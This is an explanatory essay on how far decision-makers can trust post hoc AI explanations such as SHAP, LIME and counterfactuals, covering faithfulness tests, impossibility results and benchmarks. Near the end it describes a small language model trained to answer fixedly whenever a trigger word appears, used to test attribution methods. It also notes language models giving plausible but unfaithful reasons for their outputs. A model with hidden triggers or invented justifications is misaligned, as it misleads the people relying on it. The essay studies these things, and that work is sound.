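# How far decision-makers can trust explanations of AI predictions

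## What AI explanations are and what a decision-maker needs from them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why a computer model made a particular prediction. Banks use predictive models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient has a given disease or is likely to die. The model alone returns a number or a category. An XAI method adds a short explanation, such as a list of the patient's symptoms with a weight for each, or an X-ray with colour laid over certain regions. The person who reads the explanation is usually responsible for the decision that follows, and wants to know whether the explanation is a good enough reason to follow the prediction.

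European law now gives some people a right to such a report, though this leaves open what they can safely conclude from it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company turned a customer away because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had given her a poor score. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but the agency, citing trade secrets, would not tell her clearly how it had arrived at the earlier one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled her to the relevant information about the procedure and principles behind the score, in a form she could understand. That reading was far from obvious when Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that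 the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties for the makers of high-risk systems, and these start to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027.

### How a model learns to predict

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case has features, which are pieces of input information such as income, age or a region of an image, and an outcome, which the model has to predict. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network for critical care, where the features are facts such as a patient's age and earlier illnesses, and the outcome is death or survival. The developer chooses a general type of mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program then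 changes those numbers until the function's outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. To check that the finished model is accurate for new people, developers usually test it on records they kept out of the training.

Some trained models are easy to understand. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a loan officer could work through one with three or four features by hand. Other models are much harder to follow. A random forest combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a modern neural network can contain millions of interdependent variables, according to Wachter and colleagues. Credit scoring has also become more complex. Bauer and colleagues describe lenders adding behavioural, transactional and other digital data to the traditional short list of income, employment and repayment history, because flexible models often predict better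 with more data.

This kind of opacity is a separate problem from secrecy. A loan officer who could see every parameter of the bank's neural network still could not tell from them why an application scored badly. No single parameter stands for a reason, because the effect of each depends on thousands of others.

### The kinds of explanation

One response is to use only models that people can read, such as a linear formula, a short scoring table or a small decision tree. These interpretable models serve as their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against calling a model interpretable too readily. Researchers had treated attention weights, a component of many language-processing networks, as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on what the weights revealed.

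The alternative is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Most XAI research over the past decade has been on post hoc methods. Global methods describe the model's behaviour in general. In the critical-care example, a global method would give age one importance score for the whole hospital. Local methods describe a single prediction, so each patient's age would get its own score. Someone who has just been turned down needs a local explanation. Bauer and colleagues point out that a banking supervisor may learn more from a global one, because signs of discrimination often show up only across many cases.

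Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts common kinds of explanation by the question a user would ask the model. A feature attribution answers "Why this output?" by giving each feature a score for its part in the prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for producing one. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, which colours the regions that contributed most to the prediction. For example, a cancer diagnosis becomes more credible to a radiologist if the heatmap highlights a patch of breast tissue that the radiologist also finds suspicious.

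A counterfactual explanation answers the question "What would have to be different?" by identifying a small change in the input that would change the output. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and would have offered it had the income been £45,000. There are often several such changes, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant if it involves something like age. Counterfactual explanations are attractive because nobody has to explain the model's inner workings.

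Counterfactuals are among the clearest post hoc explanations, but people still read more into them than they contain. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that a modest pay rise will let her save the difference in two years. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34, that the higher income will not count against her, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. All of this may be true for a simple model, but the counterfactual guarantees a different output only for a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000.

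An explanation by example shows the reader past cases that resemble the new one and led to a similar output. A written reason explains the output in ordinary sentences. In older systems, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations produced these sentences. A large language model can write reasons for its own answers.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME starts from one case and makes many altered copies of it, removing words at random from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs each copy through the model and records the output. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of a handful of features,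 to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The formula is designed to match the model only for cases similar to the one being explained, and it can be quite wrong elsewhere. If the model's output changes erratically even among very similar cases, no weighted sum will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how bad the fit is and show the user that estimate too.

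SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The payout is the gap between the prediction for this person and the average prediction, which they call the base value. Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the average prediction when only the features in the group $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is then

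$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins a group of features that are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that group comes before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

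For example, a lender's model predicts an average chance of repayment of 0.70 across all applicants. For one applicant, the prediction is 0.60 if only her income is known, 0.66 if only her debt is known, and 0.40 if both are known. The lender grants loans only when the prediction is above 0.50, so it refuses her.

| Order in which the features appear | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
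| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 − 0.66 = −0.26 | 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | −0.18 | −0.12 |

The two scores sum to −0.30, the gap between 0.40 and 0.70. Neither score equals any change in the prediction that would result from supplying or withholding one fact. Taken alone, income lowers the prediction by 0.10 and debt lowers it by 0.04, a total of 0.14. The remaining 0.16 comes from the combination, because this model rates a low income together with a large debt as much worse than either alone. SHAP splits that 0.16 evenly, attributing 0.08 to each feature. The safe wording, taught in the SLDS LMU course material *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, is that a feature contributed its score to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

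Two features require four averages, but twenty require more than a million, so software estimates the scores by sampling. The model can't run without a value for debt, so the software also needs a way to handle the case where only income is known. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods. The software can average the model's predictions over the debts of people with the same income as the applicant, or over the debts of everyone in the data. Both methods are called SHAP, but if income and debt are related in the population, the two averages can differ, and so can the scores.

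Lundberg and Lee proved that their formula is the only one of its type with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. SHAP is well regarded partly because of this proof, but the proof is easy to overrate. Haufe and colleagues call such properties meaningful sanity checks that do not address whether an explanation is correct or useful for a given purpose. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations with summary statistics, because each reduces a model's very complicated function to a few numbers. Scientists have misread the p-value for decades, even though it is a far simpler summary and has an agreed meaning. "Important" in "the most important features" has no agreed meaning,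 since attribution methods formalise it differently.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Research often uses two terms for the quality of an explanation, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

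An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose a heatmap for a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the film where there is no lung. The heatmap looks absurd, but it may faithfully show what a bad model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has been given a respectable reason that played no part in the prediction, in a setting where reasons carry legal weight.

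People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by inspecting the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility, and researchers have to check faithfulness by other means, such as deleting the supposedly important features and seeing how the output changes. They should also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out.

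The distinction is especially important for written explanations. A text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce what people find convincing, and nothing in that training ties the text to the computation behind the prediction. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same criticism of large language models of that time, and also criticizes researchers who evaluated the models' explanations mostly by how well they matched human expectations.

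### Three questions about one refusal

A reader who sees the loan scores of −0.18 for income and −0.12 for debt may want to know three different things: what the model used, what drives repayment in the world, and whether this refusal is right.

SHAP describes what the model used. It is calculated from the model's outputs, averaged over the features of people in the lender's records, and does not take into account whether those people repaid their loans. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for counterfactuals, which describe what the decision-maker believes and need not reflect reality. In a footnote, they imagine someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. "Had you been born in January, you would have got the loan" might then be a true explanation of the decision, but it would not be evidence that Capricorns are more trustworthy.

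An applicant who asks what she should change wants to know what drives repayment in the world, and a doctor looking for something to treat wants to know what drives the illness. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead them, because a feature can get a high score by sharing a cause with the outcome or by helping the model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues mention models that predict death in intensive care, which some researchers have combined with XAI to find promising points for intervention. Changing a feature may change the model's output without changing how ill the patient is, just as treating a symptom can leave the underlying condition untouched. In the explanation-cards paper, Günther and colleagues say that a familiar misreading is to believe that the common version of SHAP reveals real-world relationships.

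This refusal could be wrong in two senses, following definitions in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026). It is wrong about the outcome if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is wrong by the lender's own rule, which is to lend above a 0.50 chance of repayment, if the true chance for people with this income and this debt is above 0.50. The model's 0.40 is only an estimate of that chance. If 55 in 100 such applicants actually repay, the lender should have approved the loan, even though the scores of −0.18 and −0.12 correctly break down the model's mistaken 0.40. If the estimate is exact, the refusal follows the rule, but four in ten of the people the lender refuses on these grounds would have repaid.

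An applicant who doubts a refusal wants different information from one who accepts it. Advice on how to get a better result next time is usually called *recourse*, and it assumes that the decision was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability, which requires enough information to demand that the lender revoke the decision. The £45,000 in the counterfactual example offers recourse but gives the applicant no ground for saying that the bank misjudged a person on £30,000.

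People in different professions ask different versions of these questions. A regulator may ask whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician may ask whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer may ask which features the model could do without. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can answer all three questions. Most attribution methods are designed to answer the developer's.

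### From a sensible explanation to a decision

Much of the case for XAI rests on the reasoning that if an explanation looks sensible, a decision-maker can act on the prediction. In their flu example, Ribeiro and colleagues write that once the explanation lists the symptoms, the doctor "can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction". Bauer and colleagues likewise expect that explanations can help a bank's staff judge whether the reasons for a score are plausible, and so decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. This reasoning depends on five premises.

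1. The explanation describes the model. The lender's model really did lower its prediction on account of income and debt, in roughly the proportions shown.
2. Other reasonable explanations would not contradict it. A second attribution method would not put debt ahead of income, and a second model of equal accuracy would not rest on something else entirely.
3. The features relate to the outcome as the reader supposes. Low income and large debt do go with missed repayments, in the way that the loan officer has in mind.
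4. The training data, labels and test data are sound. The past borrowers resemble the present applicants, the records show what really became of their loans, and the test that established the model's accuracy was a fair one.
5. The reader can use the explanation to tell right predictions from wrong ones. On seeing the scores, the loan officer becomes more likely to overrule the bad refusals and to leave the good ones standing.

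To find out what the model used, a reader needs premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 matters even when the model stays the same, because a reader with two credible but conflicting explanations of it does not know which to believe. The model does not have to be good for this purpose, since a developer looking for faults learns most when the explanation looks absurd.

A conclusion about what drives repayment needs premises 1 to 4. It depends most on premise 3, and how strong that premise must be depends on what the reader intends to do. A forecast requires only that low income and missed repayments occur together, but advising someone to earn more in order to become a safer borrower assumes that income affects repayment, which is a much stronger assumption. Premise 4 is needed because the model learned from records. If the lender's files count every late payment as a default, the scores concern late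 payment, regardless of how the report labels them. If an equally accurate model does not use income, premise 2 fails, which is a reason to hesitate before calling income a driver.

Judging whether this refusal is right requires all five premises, at least for a reader whose only evidence is that the explanation looks sensible. Only premise 5 concerns what a person can do with the explanation. It does not follow from premise 1 or strictly require it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A faithful explanation, in turn, can fail to help users. If the estimate of 0.40 is exact, four in ten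 applicants with this income and debt would have repaid, but all ten files carry the same scores, −0.18 and −0.12, so the explanation looks equally sensible for those who would have repaid and those who would not.

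## Whether an explanation describes the model

To check premise 1, that the explanation describes the model, researchers change the input or the model and observe what happens, because reading the explanation isn't enough. These tests are good at detecting bad explanations but much less good at confirming sound ones. Since 2022, researchers have also proved limits on what a reader can learn about a complicated model from an explanation, even if the software calculates it perfectly.

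### Removing the highlighted features

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes deletion and insertion as the most popular tests. In a deletion test, the researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the highest-scoring features first. In the two-feature loan example, removing income moves the prediction from 0.40 to 0.66, while removing debt moves it only to 0.60, so income counts more in the deletion test, as it does in SHAP.

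*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways of scoring such a test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the researcher removes the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, but the two scores can conflict. Suppose a model starts everyone's risk of default at 0.10, adds 0.50 if a missed payment appears in either of two credit files, and adds 0.05 for a low income. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment in both files gets a risk of 0.65.

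| Reason given | Drop when this reason is removed (higher is better) | Drop when only this reason is kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment in the first file | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Low income | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Low income is the better explanation when judged by comprehensiveness, because the second file still shows a missed payment after the first one is removed. The missed payment is a much better explanation when judged by sufficiency, and most people would probably agree with that choice.

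Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures. Infidelity, the third measure, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change when a researcher alters the input. The choice of measure matters legally in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting those reasons, and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open. A lender's assurance that its explanations passed a faithfulness test therefore means little unless the lender names the test.

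A more serious flaw of removal is that it often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, because the researcher, as with SHAP, has to fill the gap with something, such as grey pixels or an average value. If the output then drops, the explanation may have correctly identified the evidence the model used, or the model may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two well-known fixes. ROAR, short for remove and retrain, trains the model again on the altered data so that inputs with gaps resemble what it was trained on. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may rely on features that the original ignored. ROAD fills the gaps with plausible content instead of retraining, because the shape of a gap can give away the answer, as a bird-shaped hole does in a picture of a bird.

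Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the filling, even though the network stayed the same. They proved that the ranking also depends on the filling for a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if the filling is zero and another if it is random noise. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. No existing filling they tested both removed the information and left an ordinary-looking image, though one they designed for the particular model did better.

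Tests of explanations are loose enough that a bad explanation can pass them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing measures. For text, *ICE* (2026) found that the faithfulness score of a language-model attribution could differ by up to 44 percentage points depending on how words were removed. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanation did worse than words picked at random. *ICE* recommends using at least two ways of removing words, comparing the results with random choices, and treating any conflict as real uncertainty about the explanation.

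### Scrambling the model

A heatmap that describes a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the parameters with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, until the network had lost everything it had learned, and redrew the heatmap after each step. Heatmaps made from plain gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially. So did those from GradCAM, which uses a network's later layers. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM kept producing almost the same heatmaps.

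In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong answers. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, yet some of its heatmaps still looked reasonable. If a method produces the same heatmap for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on random ones, the heatmap cannot show how scans relate to diagnoses.

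The methods that failed seem to trace outlines. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures, and the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". The result was less clear for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. After several rounds of scrambling, a viewer could still make out the bird in the heatmap, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original. Someone judging by eye would have accepted a heatmap that failed the numerical comparison.

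*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's result depends on the task and the data, and that Guided Backprop passes a modified version that uses images with several objects. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on the model in some way, but it is weak evidence that the heatmap describes the model correctly, because a method that always highlighted the *least* important pixels would pass too.

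### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows the right scores for real data, so some researchers build test cases where the right scores are known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model. Only the features that influence the model can serve as the correct answer in a test of faithfulness, because a trained model may have learned a different rule from the one the researchers built into the data.

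Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended an earlier framework based on computer-drawn birds, each made of six parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A researcher trains a network to name the type of bird, then removes one part and records the change in the output as that part's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network has already been trained on images like the altered ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built versions for silhouettes, time series and tables, tested nine explanation methods on them, and reported significant limitations in current techniques.

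This approach avoids the strange inputs, but it tests methods only on simple artificial problems. A method that does well on drawn birds may do badly on a hospital's model. The planted answer also depends on how importance is defined. In the version for tables, a feature's true importance is the change in output when its value drops by one step out of a hundred. SHAP measures importance by comparing a prediction with the average one, so it can score badly on this test even when its answer is correct by its own definition.

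### What one explanation can rule out

Even if the explanation passes every test, a reader may learn very little from it. Günther and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on informative explanations, ask how far an explanation narrows the set of functions that the model could be. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that the reader considers possible beforehand, $f$ the actual model and $x_0$ the case in hand. The prediction and then the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ each cut the set down:

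$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough. An explanation is *informative* if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

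Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random cases and each $\sigma_i$ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The formula measures how well the best function in the set can match noise. If $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})=R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$, the set can match noise just as well after the explanation as before, so almost any pattern of predictions for other people is still possible.

Two invented models show how this happens. Each predicts the chance of repayment from income alone, where $x$ is income in thousands of pounds, between 20 and 60:

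$$A(x)=0.40+0.01(x-30)$$

$$B(x)=0.40-0.01(x-30)+0.002\sin\bigl(10(x-30)\bigr)$$

For an applicant earning £30,000, both models predict 0.40 and have the same gradient at that point, where the prediction rises at a rate of 0.01 per extra £1,000. A gradient explanation would therefore be identical for both.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| £30,500 | 0.405 | 0.393 |
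| £31,000 | 0.410 | 0.389 |
| £45,000 | 0.550 | 0.249 |

A lender with a threshold of 0.50 would approve her at £45,000 under model A. Under model B, a higher income only moves her further from approval, apart from a ripple too small to see on a graph. The explanation is faithful to both models. The gradient cannot distinguish them, but LIME would if its altered copies covered a range of a few thousand pounds.

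The general proof works the same way. Any function that fits the prediction can be bent in a tiny region around the applicant until its gradient matches the explanation, without changing its predictions for anyone else. SHAP needs a different argument because its scores depend on predictions for many other people, but the outcome is similar. The table gives the main results, including those for anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and debt above £10,000", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

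| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited in size and changes gradually |
| Counterfactual from a local search | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the lender also reveals the new score |
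| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

The paper's title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, is a little broader than its theorems. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no smaller change would have flipped the decision. Both establish the model's decision throughout a region around the applicant, whereas the explanations in the table are consistent with almost any model behavior nearby. But practical counterfactual software gives no such guarantee, because it stops searching once it finds a close example.

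"Not informative" is also a technical term, and a reader can still learn something from an explanation it applies to. From the SHAP scores and the prediction, the reader can calculate the model's average prediction exactly, because the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and that average. For a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, SHAP also recovers how far each contribution is from its average. SHAP is still uninformative in the technical sense if those contributions can change arbitrarily from one feature value to the next. Premise 1 can therefore be fully true even when the explanation doesn't help the reader predict how the model will treat the next applicant.

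Günther and colleagues argue that because all the practical methods for explaining a single decision probe the model on other inputs, their explanations should reflect how it behaves on those inputs. This is their answer to the objection that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision. An explanation that limited would also leave out most of what people want from it. A loan officer who reads "low income" as a reason expects the model to treat someone with a slightly higher income a little better, and a gradient at a single point does not support that expectation.

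### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Users want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. An earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024), examines how reliably they can infer this from the feature's score, using any rule such as "a positive score means that more is better". For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, it proves that a rule's guaranteed success rates on models where the prediction rises and on models where it falls add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also reaches, with 0.5 on each.

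When a model uses a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction. Two models might both predict 0.40 for an applicant earning £30,000, with one model's predictions rising with income around that point and the other's falling. Adjusting each model's predictions for people on very different incomes can give both an average of 0.70. The applicant's score is then −0.30 under both models, although a pay rise would help her under one and hurt her under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any local behaviour and any score, provided that the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks normally are, and that the background data include people outside the neighbourhood. The same argument applies when someone checks whether a model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on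 an X-ray.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a lender's actual model was not designed to defeat SHAP. The researchers therefore also ran experiments on ten networks for each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and compared the model's behavior with what a reader would infer from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because networks trained on such data can be quite simple. On images, every method was near chance.

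*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together.

### Smooth models and certified neighbourhoods

All these results depend on what the reader is entitled to assume, so a developer can improve an explanation by disclosing more about the model. If the lender shows that its model is smooth, or is a single shallow tree, the very same gradient or SHAP scores become informative. The lender can also certify the explanation for a whole neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, for all cases $x$ and $y$ within a distance $r$ of the applicant,

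$$\|\mathcal{E}(f,x)-\mathcal{E}(f,y)\|\le\delta\,\|x-y\|$$

Suppose the lender certifies the gradient of 0.01 for incomes within £5,000 of the applicant's, with $\delta=0.001$. The gradient then stays within 0.005 of that value throughout the range, so her prediction at £35,000 must lie between 0.4375 and 0.4625. From the certificate, she can rule out model B and conclude that a £5,000 pay rise would help a little but not get her the loan. Gradient explanations with such a certificate are provably informative for any differentiable model of limited steepness.

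Few ordinary models come with these guarantees, and many do not meet the conditions. A neural network built from ReLU units, a very common design, is a function made of straight pieces joined at creases. Its gradient jumps at the creases, so it strictly fails the smoothness condition, although a certificate may still be possible for a neighbourhood that contains no crease. The result for shallow trees covers a single tree, whereas forests and similar models combine hundreds. A sum of 500 trees, each six questions deep, can amount to one tree 3,000 questions deep, and a limit that high guarantees almost nothing. Developers can train models to be smooth, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. It is not yet known how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

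Different explanations also need different remedies. A limit on the model's steepness makes counterfactuals informative if the lender reveals the new score, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP under that limit. An error bar on an explanation's scores is also not a certificate that the explanation describes the model. LIME can give different scores for the same case on different runs because it makes its altered copies at random. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose more informative copies, which makes the scores more repeatable, and attach an uncertainty to each score. But they calculate that uncertainty by assuming that a weighted sum plus noise describes the model's outputs near the case, which is part of what a sceptical reader would want to check.

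It is often better to test the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the lender can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to answer a harder question, whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. They assume a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. If a response means that the output changes by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms. That many runs takes little computation for a credit model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

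### Recent benchmarks

The theorems don't rule out explanation methods working well on typical models, and benchmarks with known correct answers give some idea of how often they do. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) made three artificial datasets with 20 features each, only five or six of which affected the label. A perfect explanation would give the remaining "noise" features a score of zero. The table shows the share of the total score that each method gave the noise features, next to the share they would get if every feature scored the same.

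| Rule behind the labels | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16% | 17% | 25% | 75% |
| Nonlinear | 41% | 62% | 45% | 75% |
| Interactions between features | 50% | 63% | 53% | 70% |

All the methods did better than giving every feature an equal score, but when features interacted, SHAP still gave half of its total to noise features, which had no bearing on the label. Some of that share may accurately reflect what the networks did. Katakam took the correct answer from the rule that generated the data, but the networks had reached 100% accuracy on training data with random errors in the labels, and they may well have used the noise features to memorise those errors. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was also promoting a new method, which gave the noise features the smallest share on all three datasets. On two real datasets,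 about incomes and credit card defaults, all the methods scored within about 2% of one another in the remove-and-retrain test, which gave little reason to prefer any of them.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set each network's parameters by hand so that they knew what it computed. When the network was a simple weighted sum, every explanation method gave nearly perfect scores. The methods did poorly when the network's gradient jumped suddenly, which can happen even where the output barely changes, and when one feature could cancel another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In the cancellation test, two programs for estimating SHAP-type scores had average squared errors of 0.055 and 0.470. Much of the error therefore came from how the scores were estimated, not from how they are defined. The benchmark also revealed that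 a widely used software library applied one step of the DeepLIFT method in the wrong place, a mistake that a reader of the finished explanation could not have noticed.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so the right explanation was that one word. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method that scored 1.00 was deleting each word in turn and checking the output. The two SHAP-type programs scored 0.67 and 0.14, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method scored above 0.08.

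*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. The researchers strengthened or weakened each feature and compared the effect on the output with the feature's SHAP score. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the direction in which it pushed the output. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

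## When explanation methods or equally accurate models disagree

Premise 2 is that other reasonable explanations would not contradict the one the reader was given. In practice, such contradictions have three sources. Two methods, such as LIME and SHAP, can give different reasons for the same prediction. One method can give different reasons when an analyst changes a setting or runs it again. A lender could also have trained an equally accurate model that refuses the same applicant for different reasons.

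### Different methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost none compared the raw scores, because LIME reports weights in a formula and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. Instead, the data scientists compared which features came top, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed the prediction. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

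Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose LIME's top three reasons for a prediction are, in order, income, debt and age, where income and debt lower the prediction and age raises it. SHAP lists income, age and debt, all lowering it.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are on both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
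| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same direction | 2/3 |
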